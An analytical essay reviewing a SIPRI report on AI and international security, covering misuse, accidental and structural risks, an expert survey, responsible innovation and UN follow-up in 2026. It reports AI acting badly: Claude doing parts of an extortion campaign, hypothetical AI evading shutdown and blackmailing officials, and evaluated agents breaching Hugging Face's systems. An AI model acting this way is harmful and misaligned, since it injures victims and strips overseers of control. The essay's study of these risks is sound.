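Misuse is the easiest danger to document. In the last days of Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, when parties were not supposed to discuss the vote in the media, an AI-generated recording appeared online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss how to commit electoral fraud. The candidate quickly denied that it was real, but the clip spread widely and a Russia-friendly candidate won. The case is good evidence that such attempts are now easy. It is only weak evidence that they succeed, because researchers still disagree about whether the recording affected the result. Nobody has firmly established that Russia was directly involved.

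In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal group had used its model Claude to plan and carry out parts of a data theft and extortion campaign. Claude selected data to steal, set the ransoms and wrote the threatening notes. A gang would previously have needed skilled people to do this.

The physical example is the commercial drone. Many models can now navigate and track people or objects by themselves. DJI, the market leader, opposes weaponizing its products, but fighters have used its drones on a massive scale in Ukraine.

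The authors admit that people have long used civilian goods for violence, and give the example of the Islamic State group's use of Toyota pick-up trucks. They think AI is different because it lowers the skill an attacker needs, increases the scale of an attack and might introduce new kinds of harm. As evidence of new harms, they cite an experiment in which researchers used generative AI to design toxic molecules. The drone case fits this argument least well, since a soldier can steer a small drone by hand and drop a grenade from it without AI.

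The war in Ukraine also makes "misuse" harder to define, since DJI may apply the word to what the Ukrainian government considers self-defence. Ukraine's armed forces have relied heavily on modified commercial technology to defend the country, and according to the report, several European governments have since become less worried about weaponization.

Accidental risks can arise without a hostile actor. Chatbots produce falsehoods, which accumulate on the internet and make reliable information harder to find. A single error rarely matters to international security, but the report raises concerns about the cumulative effect in a crisis. If a cyber incident paralysed much of a country's economy and citizens no longer trusted official statements, the government might struggle to contain public anger at whichever state people blamed, and politicians might demand retaliation against the wrong one.

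A technology can also do harm while working as intended. Social media companies designed their recommendation algorithms to show users content that suited them, and the algorithms worsened political polarization as a side effect.

Structural risks come from the progress and spread of AI as a whole. One of the report's main examples is a shift of power between states. A country with the most advanced AI could automate much of its research, pull ahead in science and use its lead to modernize its armed forces. Rivals would act before that happened. The United States has already restricted China's access to some AI chips, and China responded with, among other things, a UN General Assembly resolution criticizing export controls. Such tension can grow even if every AI system works properly and no customer misuses one.

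The authors' other structural examples are people losing skills they hand over to AI, conflict over the minerals, water and energy the industry consumes, and the open release of powerful models. They warn that open release could help armed groups, while restricting it could push states that feel left behind towards destabilizing military projects.

### What worried the experts most

The authors invited experts from government, academia, civil society and industry to a series of dialogues and asked them to rate their concern about the misuse of AI in three areas from 0 to 5, with 5 the most concerned. They also asked whether generative AI was "game-changing" in each area, meaning that it introduced new threats, or whether it mainly expanded or altered existing ones.

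| Area of misuse | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | "Game-changing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political (surveillance, deception, persuasion) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 8 of 15 |
| Cyberattacks | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 of 14 |
| Physical attacks | 1 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 of 11 |

Nobody chose 0 or 1. Political misuse scored highest, with an average of 4.9, against 4.4 for cyberattacks and 3.7 for physical attacks.

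These numbers describe the worries of at most 15 people per question, whom the authors selected and do not identify. The political category is also very broad. Elsewhere, the report says that AI did not seem to have a dramatic effect on the many elections of 2024, partly because companies and governments had taken precautions. The experts may still be right, but their concern clearly exceeded the documented damage.

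The cyber score might well be higher today. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported in its preliminary report of July 2026 that an AI model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from roughly 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, after its developers began using advanced models to look for flaws.

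Boulanin and colleagues noticed that experts tended to judge risks by what they already knew. AI researchers worried that a chatbot could give someone the knowledge to make a biological weapon. Biosecurity specialists replied that an attacker would also need intent, money and practical ability, and that such weapons had proved difficult and expensive for past state programmes to produce.

### Loss of control

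The report treats loss of control as an accidental risk. The fear is that a superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than people, would evade attempts to limit it or shut it down. In one scenario, it takes over critical infrastructure and blackmails officials into leaving it running and giving it more power. In another, it manipulates people until governments or companies make the choices it needs.

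Without taking sides, Boulanin and colleagues report that prominent figures such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton consider this increasingly plausible, while many others in the field find it highly implausible and a distraction from more urgent problems. They also note that philanthropic funding has drawn researchers towards catastrophic risks, and that specialists from the Global South often give priority to inequality and environmental damage.

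Much of the disagreement is about the speed of progress. Some sceptics, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expected a slowdown because of limits on training data, computing power and algorithms. Others argued that even if AI improved quickly, society would take decades to absorb it.

By July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had found that AI progress was not slowing and might be accelerating. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) presents this as a real case of agents with a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but the debate now concerns existing agents as well as a hypothetical superintelligence.

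### The case for responsible innovation

In their first finding, "Different diagnostics, same cure", the authors regard responsible innovation as a method, not a fixed set of rules. Developers can apply it to drones or chatbots, and use it to address crimes or accidents, so people can act before experts agree on which danger is worst.

Large companies already practise parts of responsible innovation. They use benchmarks, which are standardized sets of questions, to measure what a model knows about subjects such as chemical weapons. They also filter inputs and outputs, monitor users, and hire experts to probe models for harmful answers. Boston Dynamics developed its own methods for detecting when someone has armed one of its robot dogs. The report lists 12 companies that have published safety frameworks.

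Such testing misses some kinds of misuse. Before releasing two early language models, OpenAI concentrated on malware and misleading political content. It did not expect users to generate spam for a dubious medical product or to role-play racist fantasies.

Risk management also varies between organizations. Small companies told the authors that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority and that they lacked the resources for thorough risk assessments. Universities reward publication rather than caution, and junior researchers often do not consult the review boards that could advise them. The largest companies have the staff and money, but market pressure can weaken their commitment. Google and Anthropic reportedly hurried to release their own products after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The authors misdate the launch to late 2023.

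For this reason, Boulanin and colleagues do not think the industry can govern itself. They call risk management a collective action problem, in which each company has an incentive to do less than all of them would want. Suppose two companies have similar models ready and would like three more months of testing. Neither loses ground if both wait, but if only one does, its rival takes the customers and the public is exposed to a poorly tested model anyway. Each company therefore has a reason to hurry, even if both would prefer to wait. A common minimum standard would remove that reason, provided it also covered competitors in other countries.

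### What they recommend

The report ends with recommendations to four groups:

- Academics should set an example in their own research, teach responsible innovation in technical courses and raise possible misuse during peer review. Senior academics could make responsible practice a criterion for promotion.
- Companies should disclose more about how they assess risks and let vetted outsiders test models without the usual safety restrictions. Small firms could start with self-assessment checklists.
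- States should encourage universities to teach the subject, build facilities for independent testing and advise companies, especially small ones.
- International organizations should coordinate their work on AI and help states without testing facilities to share those of others. The UN's scientific panel should keep peace and security as a standard item on its agenda.

Companies have a reasonable objection to full disclosure. Several told the authors that details of their tests and safeguards could help an attacker get around them, and that they preferred to share this information only with each other and government agencies. Testing by vetted outsiders is a good solution because it allows independent checks without making the methods public.

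The report's requests to states are weaker than its argument. It concludes that the industry needs minimum standards and gives governments a general role in setting them. But its three specific requests concern education, testing facilities and advice, and none would stop a company from skipping its tests. The authors wanted steps that did not require a new international agreement, at a time when the US government was hostile to AI regulation. These steps are realistic, but the two companies in the example would still have a reason to hurry.

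The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which imposes obligations on developers of general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice helps them comply. Bruun and colleagues explain that the code directs developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. By January 2026 most major Western developers had signed it, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security, Meta had refused to sign, and no Chinese company had signed.

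In the November report, Palayer, Boulanin and Ovink complained that this code offered little concrete guidance on which risks to prioritize or how to assess them. In the SIPRI Yearbook 2026, however, Palayer, Boulanin and Bruun praised it for giving the industry clear guidance and a common framework. The later assessment seems fairer on the choice of risks, since the code names four.

### Can one remedy serve such different risks?

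Responsible innovation is best suited to addressing misuse, because the developer can usually change something, such as a filter or the terms of release. It is much less suited to addressing some structural risks.

A company that sells software for automating office work can check whether the product would help a fraudster, make sure that the people who label its training data receive decent pay, and choose a data centre that does not strain the local water supply. The last two steps address structural harms, so an engineer's risk assessment is of some use here. But the company cannot prevent the unemployment that a thousand such products might cause together. If it foresees unrest and withdraws its product, a competitor will probably sell something similar. The company has even less influence over arms races and export controls, because governments decide on them. These problems call for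 employment policy and diplomacy, which a risk assessment cannot replace.

Boulanin and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that responsible innovation is no "silver bullet" and no "cure-all", and claim only that it can make harm less likely or less severe. But the limit they explain is that people who focus on one set of risks may overlook others, which is a warning about doing the assessment badly. A company could assess the risk of mass unemployment or an arms race perfectly and still find that no decision of its own would make much difference. Their call for coordinated government action is a better reply, although most of what they ask of governments is help for developers.

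It is also hard to tell how well the remedy works against the risks it does suit. The authors have more evidence of what companies do than of how much harm this prevents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found the same problem across AI governance. It counted over 40 types of instrument, including laws, technical standards and company codes, and concluded that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness.

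### What happened to the recommendations in 2026

The UN panel to which the SIPRI report addresses its request can consider most of the dangers that Palayer and his co-authors describe, but not military AI. The General Assembly had limited the panel to non-military matters in August 2025, before the report came out.

The panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, one of which combines security with "systems and environmental implications". That chapter discusses cyberattacks and loss of control. International peace and security has no chapter of its own and is not on the panel's non-exhaustive list of subjects for future briefs, which includes the environment, child safety and financial markets. In September 2026 the panel came closer to SIPRI's request when it suggested, in a brief prompted by the Hugging Face breach, that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. There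 is no public sign that the panel was following the November 2025 report's advice.

The other recommendations have had even less visible effect. In July 2026 the panel still described the institutions needed for independent risk assessment as "embryonic". The United States rejected the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, arguing that centralized control would stifle innovation, so international coordination also lacks an important participant. There is no public evidence that a government, company or university changed its practice because of the report.

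In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced that its first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. If that report also lacks a chapter on peace and security, it will be hard to argue that the panel has made the subject a standard part of its reports.
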